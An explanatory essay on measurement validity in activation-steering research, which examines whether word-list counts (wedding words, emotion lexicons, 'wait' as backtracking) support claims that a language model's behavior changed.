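# Word Counts as Evidence That Steering Changed a Language Model's Behavior

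## Steering, word lists and what it means for a measure to be valid

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations during generation. Activations are the numbers each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Steering does not change the model's trained weights or require a change to the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models flatter users more or less, refuse requests more often, and write more about a topic such as weddings.

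Many studies count words to check whether steering a model worked. Researchers list words that should become more frequent, generate text with and without steering, and compare the counts. The counts measure vocabulary, but researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about something else, for instance that the model has become more cautious or less honest. Whether the counts support such a conclusion is a question of measurement, of a kind that psychologists had studied for decades before language models existed.

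### How steering works

A common form of steering starts from two sets of prompts. The prompts in set P show the property that the researcher wants, and those in set N show its absence or its opposite. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, averages them within each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on P) − (mean activation on N)

The difference v is the steering vector. While the model generates text, the researcher adds v to the activation h at the chosen layer, multiplied by the steering strength α:

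h′ = h + αv

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) presents the method in this form. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the mean activation is (3, 1) on P and (1, 2) on N, then v is (2, −1). With α = 1.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (3, 2.5).

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented an early version in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They paired two copies of each multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that showed a behavior and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They averaged the difference in activations over many pairs and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. One of their vectors was for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A Llama 2 model praised a user's plan to eat only dessert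 when they added this vector at layer 13, and warned about sugar and fat when they subtracted it.

The steering vector may contain more than the researcher intended. Wang and colleagues point out that the two sets of prompts often also differ in length, syntax, wording or answer format, and that the subtraction keeps those differences. This matters especially for word counts because, if the prompts in P share a vocabulary, the vector may make that vocabulary more likely without doing much else.

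Steering can also damage fluency. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human readers both judged open-ended answers to be worse at larger multipliers, and they limited α for that reason. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searches for the α that expresses a trait most strongly while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or above. The trade-off between a stronger effect and worse side effects seems to be general. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods and baselines on two Gemma 2 models and found that the effect on the target and the side effects usually both grow with steering strength.

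At the far end of this range, the output degenerates. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered a small model toward the concept "carrot", and it repeated the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The cases where steering introduced the concept but degraded the text came from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The same methods barely introduced the concept in instruction-tuned models.

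### Scoring a text with a lexicon

A lexicon is a fixed list of words, word stems or phrases that a researcher takes as signs of some property of a text. Each occurrence of a listed item is a hit. Psychologists have long counted hits with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Its 2007 dictionary, which Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues describe in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*, held almost 4,500 words and stems. The program looks up each word of a text and adds one to the count for every category it belongs to. "Cried" counts toward five categories, including sadness and past tense. The stem "hungr*" matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest".

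Suppose that a researcher wants to make a model more cheerful and uses the lexicon glad, happy, joy*, love*, smil*. The steered model writes: "Maria was glad that the rain had stopped. She would love to call herself happy, but the funeral was tomorrow." This invented completion has 20 words and three hits (glad, love, happy), which the researcher can score in three ways:

- The raw count is 3.
- The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of words, here 3/20 or 15 percent. Most LIWC scores are hit rates. The help page of LIWC gives the example of a blog with a positive-emotion score of 4.20, which means that 4.20 percent of all its words were positive emotion words.
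- The any-hit score is the share of texts with at least one hit. The completion about Maria has one, so by itself it scores 1 out of 1. If 50 of 200 completions contain a hit, the any-hit score is 25 percent.

The choice of score matters because if the model had written the same two sentences twice, the raw count would have doubled without changing the other two scores. All three scores are high for this completion, but few readers would call it cheerful.

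Word counts are still attractive, partly because they take very little computation. LIWC2007 typically processed a page in a fraction of a second on the computers of its time. Anyone who runs the same list over the same texts with the same matching rules gets the same number, and readers can inspect the list and every hit. Word counts also don't require a second model, whose mistakes someone would have to check.

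Simple counts can also be informative. Macocco and colleagues computed the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency scores from a model judge, a language model that rates another model's output. Perplexity, a more elaborate measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, had a correlation of zero with the same scores. These correlations are between averages over many texts, so they don't show that the ratio can measure the fluency of a single completion.

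### Precision, recall and specificity

To learn how well the cheerfulness lexicon works, somebody has to read the texts. Suppose that readers label 200 completions as cheerful or not, and the researcher compares their labels with the hits:

| | Cheerful | Not cheerful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hit | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No hit | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision, the share of texts with a hit that are cheerful, is 30 of 50, or 60 percent. Recall, the share of cheerful texts that have a hit, is 30 of 40, or 75 percent. Specificity, the share of non-cheerful texts that have no hit, is 140 of 160, or 87.5 percent.

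Precision depends on how common the property is, even when recall and specificity stay fixed. If only 8 of the 200 completions were cheerful, the lexicon would flag 6 of them along with 24 of the other 192, and precision would drop to 20 percent. Steering experiments often start from a baseline like this, because the unsteered model rarely shows the property the researcher wants to produce.

The any-hit score follows from the same quantities. If p is the true share of cheerful texts, then

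any-hit score = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

In the table, the any-hit score is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80, or 25 percent, while the true share is 20 percent. Steered and unsteered text can still be compared despite this overestimate if recall and specificity are the same in both. But suppose steering makes the model's prose more flowery without making any more of it cheerful, and specificity therefore falls to 75 percent. The any-hit score rises to 35 percent, although the true share is still 20 percent. Measurement error that differs between steered and unsteered text is called differential error.

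### Construct validity

These calculations treat the readers' labels as correct, but no label is definitive for properties such as cheerfulness or deceptiveness. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that an investigator must examine construct validity whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured.

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation as a statement about sweat. But anyone who offers it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as that the test might measure academic ambition. That requires other findings, such as correlations with ratings of tenseness and no correlation with career goals. Similarly,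 a hit count is unproblematic as a statement about words, but it needs further support when a researcher reads it as a measure of something else.

When a measure disagrees with a human label, the measure may be right. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and which later proved to be a much better instrument than that sense. A word count could in principle also come to be trusted over human labels, but only through a pattern of successful predictions.

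Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to tests of language models. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 articles published between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4 percent presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Steering experiments differ from benchmarks, but the two fields share many methods.

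Measurement theorists now mostly hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to the test itself, a view that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to the psychologist Samuel Messick, among others. In one experiment with LIWC, 72 students wrote essays, four judges rated them, and the researchers correlated the ratings with the LIWC scores. The correlation was 0.87 for words about family, 0.41 for positive emotion and 0.07 for sadness. Pennebaker and colleagues call the overall agreement high, which is fair for family but hard to defend for sadness. The program, essays and judges were the same for every category, so a claim that LIWC is valid means little unless it specifies the category and the purpose.

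### From words to behavior

Researchers use a rise in hits to support three claims. The word claim is that the steered model used the listed words more. The text claim is that the steered text has a different topic or tone. The behavior claim is that the steered model does something it would not otherwise have done, such as refusing, deceiving or deferring to the user.

The word claim needs only correct matching and enough samples to rule out chance. A handful of prompts may give a misleading average, because steering is uneven across inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews evidence that a vector with a positive effect on average can do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. If the steering was meant only to make the model use certain words, the researcher needs to establish only the word claim.

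For anything more, the researcher needs an argument. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the scores to the conclusion, and then judging whether each is plausible. For a word count, the argument from the word claim to the behavior claim needs at least these premises:

1. In the generated texts, the listed words have the meaning for which the researcher listed them. Ambiguous words, negation and quotation threaten this premise. They produce false hits, which lower precision and specificity.
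2. The list covers the ways in which the model expresses the property. Gaps in the list threaten this premise, because they lower recall. A model that merely switches from unlisted to listed expressions gains hits while the property stays the same.
3. The lexicon is as accurate on steered text as on unsteered text. Differential error threatens this premise.
4. The additional hits come from coherent text. Degenerate output threatens this premise: two of the ten words in the carrot sentence are "carrot", a hit rate of 20 percent.
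5. The change in topic or tone goes together with a change in the target behavior. The threat here is a mismatch between the property of the text and the behavior, as when a model apologizes at length and then does what the user asked.
6. The change in behavior extends beyond the prompts in the experiment to the situations that the claim covers. Unrepresentative prompts threaten this premise.

Premises 1 to 4 support the text claim, and premises 5 and 6 are needed to get from the text claim to the behavior claim. A better lexicon can help with premises 1 to 3 but not with premise 5, because even a perfect detector of apologetic tone detects only tone. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes the general point that a score is not evidence about parts of the work that the scoring never checked. For a model that can delete files or send messages, the unchecked part may include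 everything it did besides writing.

How much the argument relies on premise 5 depends on the target behavior. A refusal consists largely of what the model writes, so a list of refusal phrases can measure it fairly directly. Deception depends on how the model's statements relate to the information it had, and no list of words can capture that relation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which more general inferences require stronger conditions and more evidence from the researcher.

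Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported findings can fail to support a joint conclusion because they concern different systems or conditions, even if both use the same term. For example, one study might find that refusal phrases reliably accompany refusals in an ordinary chatbot, and another that steering makes those phrases more frequent. Both may be right, but concluding that steering produced more refusals also requires evidence that the phrases still accompany refusals in the steered model, which neither study tested.

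## How steering studies have used word counts

Published studies have counted wedding words in the output of models steered to talk about weddings, and joyful words in the output of models steered to offer emotional support. The first count measures the target behavior much more directly than the second, so similar counts support different claims in the two cases.

### Wedding words in Activation Addition

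In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the model's activations on a blank prompt from its activations on the word "weddings". They counted a text as wedding-related if it contained at least one of nine words: wedding, weddings, wed, marry, married, marriage, bride, groom and honeymoon.

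The main test used the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". For each of the 48 layers, it used 200 completions of 40 tokens (words or word fragments), generated with the vector added at that layer at a steering strength of 1. The two measures were the average number of hits and the any-hit score. Steering had an effect from the first layer on, worked best at layer 6 and weakened after that. At the best layer, more than 90 percent of the completions contained a listed word, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

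Turner and colleagues used a frequency penalty of 1, so each time a token appeared, the model became less likely to choose it again. This lowers raw counts by discouraging completions that repeat "wedding", though it may also push the model from "wedding" to another word on the list. The penalty has little effect on the any-hit score. They also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 30 percent of the probability. Completions sampled this way tend to be similar, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 more varied texts would. Even so, neither chance nor the choice of the best layer out of 48 can plausibly explain a gap between 180 and 4 texts out of 200.

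Two further tests used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the vector added at layer 16. Here the model wrote nothing and only assigned probabilities to the tokens of existing texts. For the first test, the researchers sampled 300,000 documents, half of them with at least one of the nine words, and grouped them by the frequency of those words. For each group they compared the steered and the unsteered model:

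X = (mean log-probability per token with steering) − (mean log-probability per token without steering)

perplexity ratio = exp(−X)

(The paper puts the minus sign outside the exponential, apparently by mistake.) A ratio below 1 means the steered model predicted the texts better. The ratio fell as wedding words became more frequent, and steering made little difference on unrelated texts. But the researchers grouped the documents by the same nine words, so steering could have produced this pattern just by raising the probabilities of those words.

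The second test did not depend on the list in this way. The researchers took 500 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens and calculated how steering changed the average log-probability of each distinct token that occurred more than 20 times. The tokens whose average rose most were mainly related to weddings. Those whose average fell most had no common theme and changed less.

For this prompt, the evidence for the word claim is strong. The evidence for the text claim is also good, because a 40-token passage that contains "bride" or "honeymoon" is usually about a wedding, although a passing mention of a married friend is enough for a hit. The target behavior was talking about weddings, so the behavior claim is nearly the same as the text claim. The count does not show whether the effect extends to other prompts. Turner and colleagues also speculate that steering changes which goals are active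 in the model. The count cannot support that idea, because a model can write about weddings without having any goal related to them.

### How evaluation has changed since

In 2024, Turner and colleagues revised the paper as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They kept the wedding count and added a test that used GPT-3.5 to judge whether completions were about a given topic. Steering raised the share of on-topic completions by 5 to 20 percent for every topic except art. They also used classifiers to score toxicity and sentiment, and measured fluency and relevance to the prompt.

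When Turner and colleagues steered Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, the success rate rose from 0.42 to 0.67, but disfluency also rose, from 6.1 to 15.2, and relevance fell from 0.43 to 0.28.

Other researchers also began to score text quality alongside the intended effect. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), which includes a wedding vector, plots behavior scores against coherence scores as steering strength grows. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a model judge classifies outputs as understeered, successful or oversteered. One oversteered answer to "What is machine learning?" is little more than a row of emojis. Emojis were the steering target, so that answer would score very high on an emoji count.

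Yang and colleagues use 15 metrics, which also cover the model's abilities and safety. Model judges now make many of the measurements that once relied on word lists, and some studies compare their ratings with people's. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 human raters ranked five methods in the same order as the judge. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns, however, that steering studies typically rely on a single model judge and that the reliability of such judges is still poorly understood.

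Researchers still use word counts when the target seems to have its own vocabulary. They have counted emotion words, hesitation words, refusal phrases (*Genesis Steering*, 2026), and self-descriptive words such as "shimmer" (*When Models Examine Themselves*, 2026).

### Emotion words in steered conversations

Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Conversations*, wanted to make Llama 3.1 8B more emotionally supportive and more open about feelings. They built one vector for each aim from pairs of contrasting texts. The first pair for support contrasts an expression of sympathy and willingness to listen with a request for the next logical action. GPT-4 wrote at least ten more examples of each kind. They added the vectors at the last 15 positions of the prompt and had the model reply in text-message conversations.

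They scored the replies mainly with word lists. NRC EmoLex links words to emotions such as joy and fear, and to positive or negative sentiment. Empath has categories for themes such as help, communication and listening. The researchers also counted first-person pronouns and politeness markers, and used a classifier to label each reply as positive or negative. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Support vector: before → after | p | Disclosure vector: before → after | p |
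|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy (EmoLex) | 0.125 → 0.135 | 0.031 | 0.122 → 0.139 | <0.001 |
| Positive words (EmoLex) | 0.230 → 0.249 | 0.010 | 0.227 → 0.257 | <0.001 |
| Fear (EmoLex) | 0.057 → 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.057 → 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Listening (Empath) | 0.303 → 0.319 | 0.011 | 0.306 → 0.346 | <0.001 |
| Help (Empath) | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.208 | 0.009 → 0.010 | 0.252 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.452 → 0.501 | <0.001 | 0.455 → 0.514 | <0.001 |

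The classifier also labelled more replies as positive with either vector. Niranjan and colleagues conclude that the results show "increased emotional support and self-disclosure" without a loss of fluency, and they take the extra pronouns as a sign of greater personal engagement.

The size of these shifts is unclear. The paper describes the scores as hit rates, but a pronoun score of 0.452 would then mean that about 45% of words were "I", "me" or similar. Ordinary English uses far fewer of these pronouns, so the scores may be on another scale. If the joy score is a hit rate, steering added one joyful word per 100 words.

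The significance tests raise a different problem. The researchers compared averages with Welch's t-test and categories with a chi-square test. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if steering had no effect. Among dozens of tests, a few will fall below 0.05 by luck. Niranjan and colleagues therefore describe a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which

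p ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

The result at that rank and all results with smaller p-values count as significant. But the p-values in the paper's tables match the uncorrected values for the test statistics. For joy under the support vector, for instance, t = 2.159 corresponds to an uncorrected p of 0.031.

When the correction covers all 44 tests in the tables, the joy result under the support vector is no longer significant, because its p-value ranks 23rd and exceeds the limit of 0.026 for that rank. The increase in positive words under the same vector remains significant. If the correction covers only the eight EmoLex tests for the support vector, neither result is significant. The pronoun results and the increases in joy and positive words under the disclosure vector are significant either way.

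A more basic problem is that both vectors raised the same scores. The self-disclosure vector raised joy, positive words and listening words more than the support vector did, so if these words measured emotional support, it would be the better vector for support. The Empath categories for help, healing and strength, which seem closer to support, did not change significantly with either vector. The counts therefore cannot distinguish support from disclosure, or either of them from a generally more emotional style.

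The steering vectors may also have picked up counted words from the example texts. The first supportive text contains "I'm" and "listen", while its unsupportive counterpart has no "I" or "my". Wang and colleagues describe this risk for prompt sets that differ in wording. Wording differences explain the rise in pronouns under the disclosure vector less easily, because the impersonal text for that vector also uses "I", "my" and "myself".

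The study reasonably supports the word claim for positive words and pronouns, and the classifier is separate evidence that the replies were more positive in tone. The behavior claim remains open. "I'm happy to say that I never had that problem" contains two first-person pronouns and a joyful word, but it would not comfort a friend who has just lost a job. The study reports no fluency scores or ratings of whether the replies were supportive.

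### "Wait" as a sign of backtracking

Reasoning models write out long trains of thought before they answer. They often write "Wait" or "Hmm" and then try another approach, which researchers call backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, steered a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B toward backtracking and measured the effect by how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared in its output.

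The steering vector raised the hit rate more than random noise or any of four other interventions did. This comparison was needed because noise alone also made "wait" more frequent. The researchers also checked whether the vector simply raised the probability of words like "wait" directly, and found that a vector taken from the base model, before its reasoning training, did not raise it directly. These checks make it more plausible that steering affected something besides word choice.

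Ward and colleagues then tested the count itself, which few steering studies do. They compared sentences containing "wait" with the labels of a model judge, GPT-4o, at four steering strengths:

| Steering strength | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 | 63% | 67% |
| 8 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 48% | 63% |

Precision fell from 0.63 at strength 0 to 0.48 at strength 8. It should have risen if steering made backtracking more common while recall and specificity stayed the same, so the fall suggests that steering lowered specificity and introduced differential error. If the number of sentences with "wait" doubled between these strengths, the number that the judge confirms would rise by only about half (2 × 0.48/0.63 = 1.52).

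Labeling errors by the judge, GPT-4o, may partly explain the drop in precision. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they considered about 83 percent of the hits to be real backtracking, and they noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labeled backtracking as something else, such as uncertainty. They give only one figure from their own reading, so it is unclear whether precision also fell by their standard.

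The study thus supports the claim about word counts. It also supports the claim that the steered text contains more passages in which the model announces a change of approach, though the size of that effect is somewhat uncertain. It doesn't establish whether the model reconsiders more. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that extends or revises the reasoning from one that introduces a double check after the model has reached its solution. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90 percent of reflections in eight models confirmed the existing answer, and the share that corrected a wrong one was mostly below 2 percent.

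A longer word list does not necessarily help. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" accounted for about 97 percent of the matches from a list of reflection words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that keyword lists also miss reflection expressed in other ways. The model judge in that study made mistakes too, particularly on long and complex responses.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used an any-hit score with 13 phrases, including "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck". They steered Qwen3-8B along a direction that they interpret as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track. Steering toward a high estimate made math solutions less likely to contain one of the phrases, and steering toward a low estimate made them more likely to. A single "actually" in a long solution counts as a hit, so the score is a weak measure of how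 much the model backtracked.

Jiang and colleagues have other evidence that steering affects confidence. Steering toward a high estimate made the model answer "yes" more often when asked whether a partial solution would turn out correct, and less often when asked whether it would turn out incorrect, which rules out a mere preference for the word "yes". The same steering also led to fewer comments in the model's code. Together these results are stronger evidence of a change in expressed confidence than the phrase list alone, but none of them shows whether the model abandoned an approach.

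Some researchers use the words only as a first step. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, first measured the probability that "Wait", "But" or a similar word comes next after the model proposes an answer. They call this a limited approximation and also measure what the model does afterwards. On average across three models, steering toward confidence from the middle of a solution cut the number of further answer proposals by about 4 and the length by about 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. This supports the claim that steering changed the models' behavior by making them stop earlier, but not that they changed their minds less often. Without steering, 84 to 89 percent of the solutions contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed five to nine times on average, so much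 of what steering removed was probably repeated checking.

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used keywords to find reflective passages and built their steering vector from them, but judged the effect of steering by reasoning length and accuracy. In their best case, steering against reflection shortened the reasoning by 43 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

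Without such outcomes, researchers can easily read a change in a count as either meaningful or negligible. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026), steering reduced the average number of "wait"s per sample from 9.40 to 7.63. The paper calls this 19 percent drop slight and takes it as a sign that the model still reflected, whereas Niranjan and colleagues treat an 8 percent rise in joy words as evidence of more emotional support. Neither study had established beforehand how large a change in the count had to be to matter.

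Accuracy can also show a change in behavior that counts of hesitation words alone could not. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), steering a feature associated with conversational surprise led a model to challenge its earlier steps with phrases such as "Wait, let me see". Its accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Steering randomly chosen features helped much less. The model clearly improved at the task, but the accuracy figures do not show how much of the gain came from the passages that begin with "wait".

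## Words with several meanings and words out of context

To conclude more than that certain words became more frequent, a researcher has to assume that those words carry their intended meaning. In ordinary English, they often don't. LIWC's list of positive emotion words includes "play", presumably because people enjoy playing. *Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) quotes one Facebook user who invites everyone to a play, another who wants a video file to play on a games console, and a third who is off to play with some new chalk. LIWC counts "play" as a positive emotion word in all three posts, but only the one about the chalk seems to express positive emotion.

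### How a hit can be false

In the invitation, "play" is a noun, but the list is meant to count the verb. In the question about the video file, it is a verb, but in the wrong sense. Linguists call both problems lexical ambiguity.

Even when a word has the intended sense, the rest of the sentence can cancel its significance. "Don't be afraid to fail" contains a negative emotion word but offers encouragement. People who wish they could be happy are probably not happy. LIWC scores "afraid" and "happy" the same with or without "don't" and "wish". *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), a study of language and depression, still lists the scope of negation among the things such a dictionary cannot model.

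Quotation causes similar trouble. Philosophers distinguish using a word, as in "Bananas have a peel", from mentioning it, as in "'Bananas' has 7 letters". Replies that rebut hateful or false statements tend to repeat part of what they reject. In the 1,826 statement-reply pairs studied in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024), the longest passage shared by the two averaged 3.44 words. A list of hateful phrases would therefore often flag the rebuttal too, and a model steered to argue against prejudice could score higher on that list than a model that avoids the subject. Ignoring text inside quotation marks would not solve this, because people often omit the marks in informal writing.

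Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a word without any marker at all, as when somebody writes "Great, another delay."

Stems also produce false hits. LIWC's stem "numb*" is meant to catch "numbness", but it also matches "number", so a post that thanks someone for a phone number counts as negative emotion. Since "number" is much more common than "numb", one poorly chosen stem can produce more false hits than true ones.

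Ambiguity is a much smaller problem for some lexicons than for others. Of the nine wedding words that Turner and colleagues counted, "groom" can also mean to brush a horse, but "bride" and "honeymoon" almost always relate to marriage. Many common emotion words, such as "like", "well" and "good", have several everyday uses.

### How often emotion words miss on Facebook

Schwartz and colleagues drew 1,000 posts from a collection of 12.7 million Facebook status updates. Half contained a word from LIWC's positive emotion list and half a word from its negative emotion list. Three judges read each post and decided by majority vote whether the word contributed to the emotion in its sentence. Precision was 67.9 percent for positive words, 72.8 percent for negative words and 70.4 percent overall.

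The judges often found the decision difficult. All three agreed on 74.4 percent of the posts, compared with the 34.3 percent expected by chance. The standard was also lenient. Any contribution to the emotion was enough, so the judges accepted "happy" in "Happy New Year". A stricter standard would have given a lower precision.

One annotator then took 100 of the false hits and assigned each to the best explanation:

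| Reason | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | A file that will "play" on a console | 38 |
| Wrong part of speech | Coming to "the play" | 15 |
| Negation | "all work no play" | 16 |
| Wish | Wishing for more hours to play a game | 6 |
| Unintended match with a stem | "number" for numb* | 5 |
| Other | Sarcasm, memes, posts in other languages | 24 |

The counts add up to 104, so either the paper contains a small mistake or a few posts received two labels. Either way, about half of the errors came from lexical ambiguity and about a fifth from negation and wishes. Stems caused few errors, despite the striking examples.

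Every post in the sample contained a hit, so the study could not measure recall. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how people express grievances in five languages, warns that "a lexicon cannot validate itself on the examples it selected". Its three annotators agreed that some texts the lexicon had scored as negative contained evidence of grievance. Considering a post's context helped most with those texts and with grievances that were quoted, implicit or spread over several sentences.

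### Removing ambiguous words from the list

Since ambiguity caused the most errors, Schwartz and colleagues tried deleting ambiguous words from the lexicon. They gave each word a score called top sense probability, or TSP:

TSP = (p_mfp × p_mfs)²

Here p_mfp is the share of a word's uses that belong to its most frequent part of speech, and p_mfs is the share of those uses that have the most frequent sense. Suppose a word is a verb in 80 percent of its uses, and 60 percent of the verb uses have the most frequent sense. Then 48 percent of all its uses have that sense (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), and squaring 0.48 gives a TSP of 0.23.

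The TSP uses the square of the top sense's share because a hit involves the word twice, once in the lexicon and once in the text. If the two are independent, the TSP is the probability that both have the top sense. The researchers estimated the shares from general collections of English text, including one with hand-labeled word senses. They replaced each stem with the words it matched in a million tweets, leaving out rare ones, and kept any word they had no sense data for, such as "haha".

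They then deleted all words with a TSP at or below a threshold and checked which of the 1,000 labeled hits remained:

| Threshold | Hits remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70.4% |
| 0.10 | 815 | 71.3% |
| 0.50 | 471 | 77.3% |
| 0.90 | 237 | 75.5% |

The threshold of 0.50 worked best and would remove the word in the example. It reduced the share of false hits from 29.6 to 22.7 percent, but it also reduced the number of true hits from about 704 to about 364. The shortened list lost about 340 true hits and 189 false ones, so almost two thirds of the deleted hits were correct.

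That loss is acceptable for someone with millions of posts, and often for a steering researcher, who can generate more completions. But more text does not help detect kinds of expression that the list no longer covers. If a steered model shows cheerfulness mainly through "good" and "well", a list without those words may miss the change.

The TSP also ignores the sentence around the word, so it does not account for negation, wishes or sarcasm. It does not identify the sense that the lexicon's creators intended. A word's dominant sense can be the wrong one, or several of its senses can express the emotion. These exceptions may explain why precision stopped improving after 0.50. The researchers picked the best threshold on the same 1,000 posts that they used to evaluate it, so the 77.3 percent is probably slightly too high.

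When researchers can choose the target word, it is easier to avoid ambiguity from the start. Wang and colleagues, who steer at the level of word senses, used only target nouns whose dominant sense accounts for at least 70 percent of uses.

### A precision of 31 percent in a support group

Bantum and Owen (2009), in *Evaluating the Validity of Computerized Content Analysis Programs*, found a much lower precision than the Facebook study did. They tested LIWC on texts by 63 women with breast cancer in an online support group. LIWC found most of the emotion words that human coders had marked, with a recall of 0.88, but its precision was only 0.31. A second program, PCAD, had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.19.

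*Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) reran the same texts through three versions of LIWC. Recall rose from 0.86 with the 2001 dictionary to 0.90 with the larger dictionaries of 2007 and 2015, but precision fell from 0.33 to 0.27. The 2015 version was meant to reduce errors with "like" by counting it as an emotion word only in phrases such as "I like" or "they like", but overall precision in this sample hardly differed between the 2007 and 2015 versions.

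Precision was low despite high specificity because emotional words were rare. With the 2001 dictionary, LIWC left 96.7 percent of the non-emotional words unflagged, but the coders had marked only 1.8 percent of all words as emotional. In 1,000 words, LIWC would thus find about 15 of the 18 emotional words and also flag about 32 of the 982 others, so only about a third of its hits would be right. McDonnell and colleagues expect precision to be even lower among people who express less emotion than cancer patients do.

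In the Facebook study, Schwartz and colleagues found a precision of about 70 percent with the 2007 version of the dictionary, while the same version reached only 27 percent on the support group texts. Since the version was the same, the gap more likely arose because the two teams defined a correct hit differently. The Facebook judges accepted any word that added to the emotion in its sentence. The support group coders looked for emotional expression in context and assigned a category to the word that captured it most acutely. They also had to separate emotional from physical pain. In "I'm so happy and thankful", the Facebook judges would probably have accepted both emotion words, while the coders might have marked only one. The texts also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the definition.

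A steering study therefore cannot reuse the precision figures from either of these papers. It needs a definition of a true hit that fits its own claim. For example, "Happy New Year" is reasonable evidence of a friendly tone but poor evidence that a model has started to describe itself as happy.

### The angry pager

False hits can also create a trend. In 2010 Back, Küfner and Egloff published an analysis of messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on September 11, 2001. They counted emotion words with LIWC and found that anger rose steadily throughout the day.

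In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) searched 280,074 of the messages and found 16,624 anger words. Of these, 5,974 (35.9 percent) came from nearly identical messages to a single pager. Each was an automatic request to reboot a computer and contained the word "CRITICAL". LIWC counts "critical" as an anger word because it can mean disparaging, but here it meant urgent.

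The first of these reboot requests arrived at 11:42 a.m. By 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving an average of 46 every five minutes. Total message traffic declined from the afternoon on, so the requests made up a growing share of it. When Pury removed them, the correlation between time of day and the number of anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20.

Even without the reboot requests, messages still contained about twice as many anger words after the first attack as before it (0.039 against 0.019 per message), but there was no clear upward trend after the attack. The original researchers conceded the flaw, according to Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*.

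The reboot requests misled the researchers because they became more common over the study period. If they had stayed a constant share of traffic, they would have raised the level of anger words without producing a trend. Pury recommends reading samples of each key word in context and looking for repeated false hits.

Language models' stock phrases could have the same effect. If steering makes a chatbot open more of its replies with "I'm happy to help", the count of positive emotion words rises even if nothing else in the replies becomes more cheerful.

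### The same count under steering

Suppose a researcher steers a model to express more fear and counts words such as "afraid" in equal amounts of steered and unsteered text. The unsteered text has 20 hits. Fifteen express fear and five are polite formulas such as "I'm afraid the museum closes at five," so precision is 75 percent. The steered text has 30 hits, but only 15 express fear and the rest are polite formulas, so precision is 50 percent.

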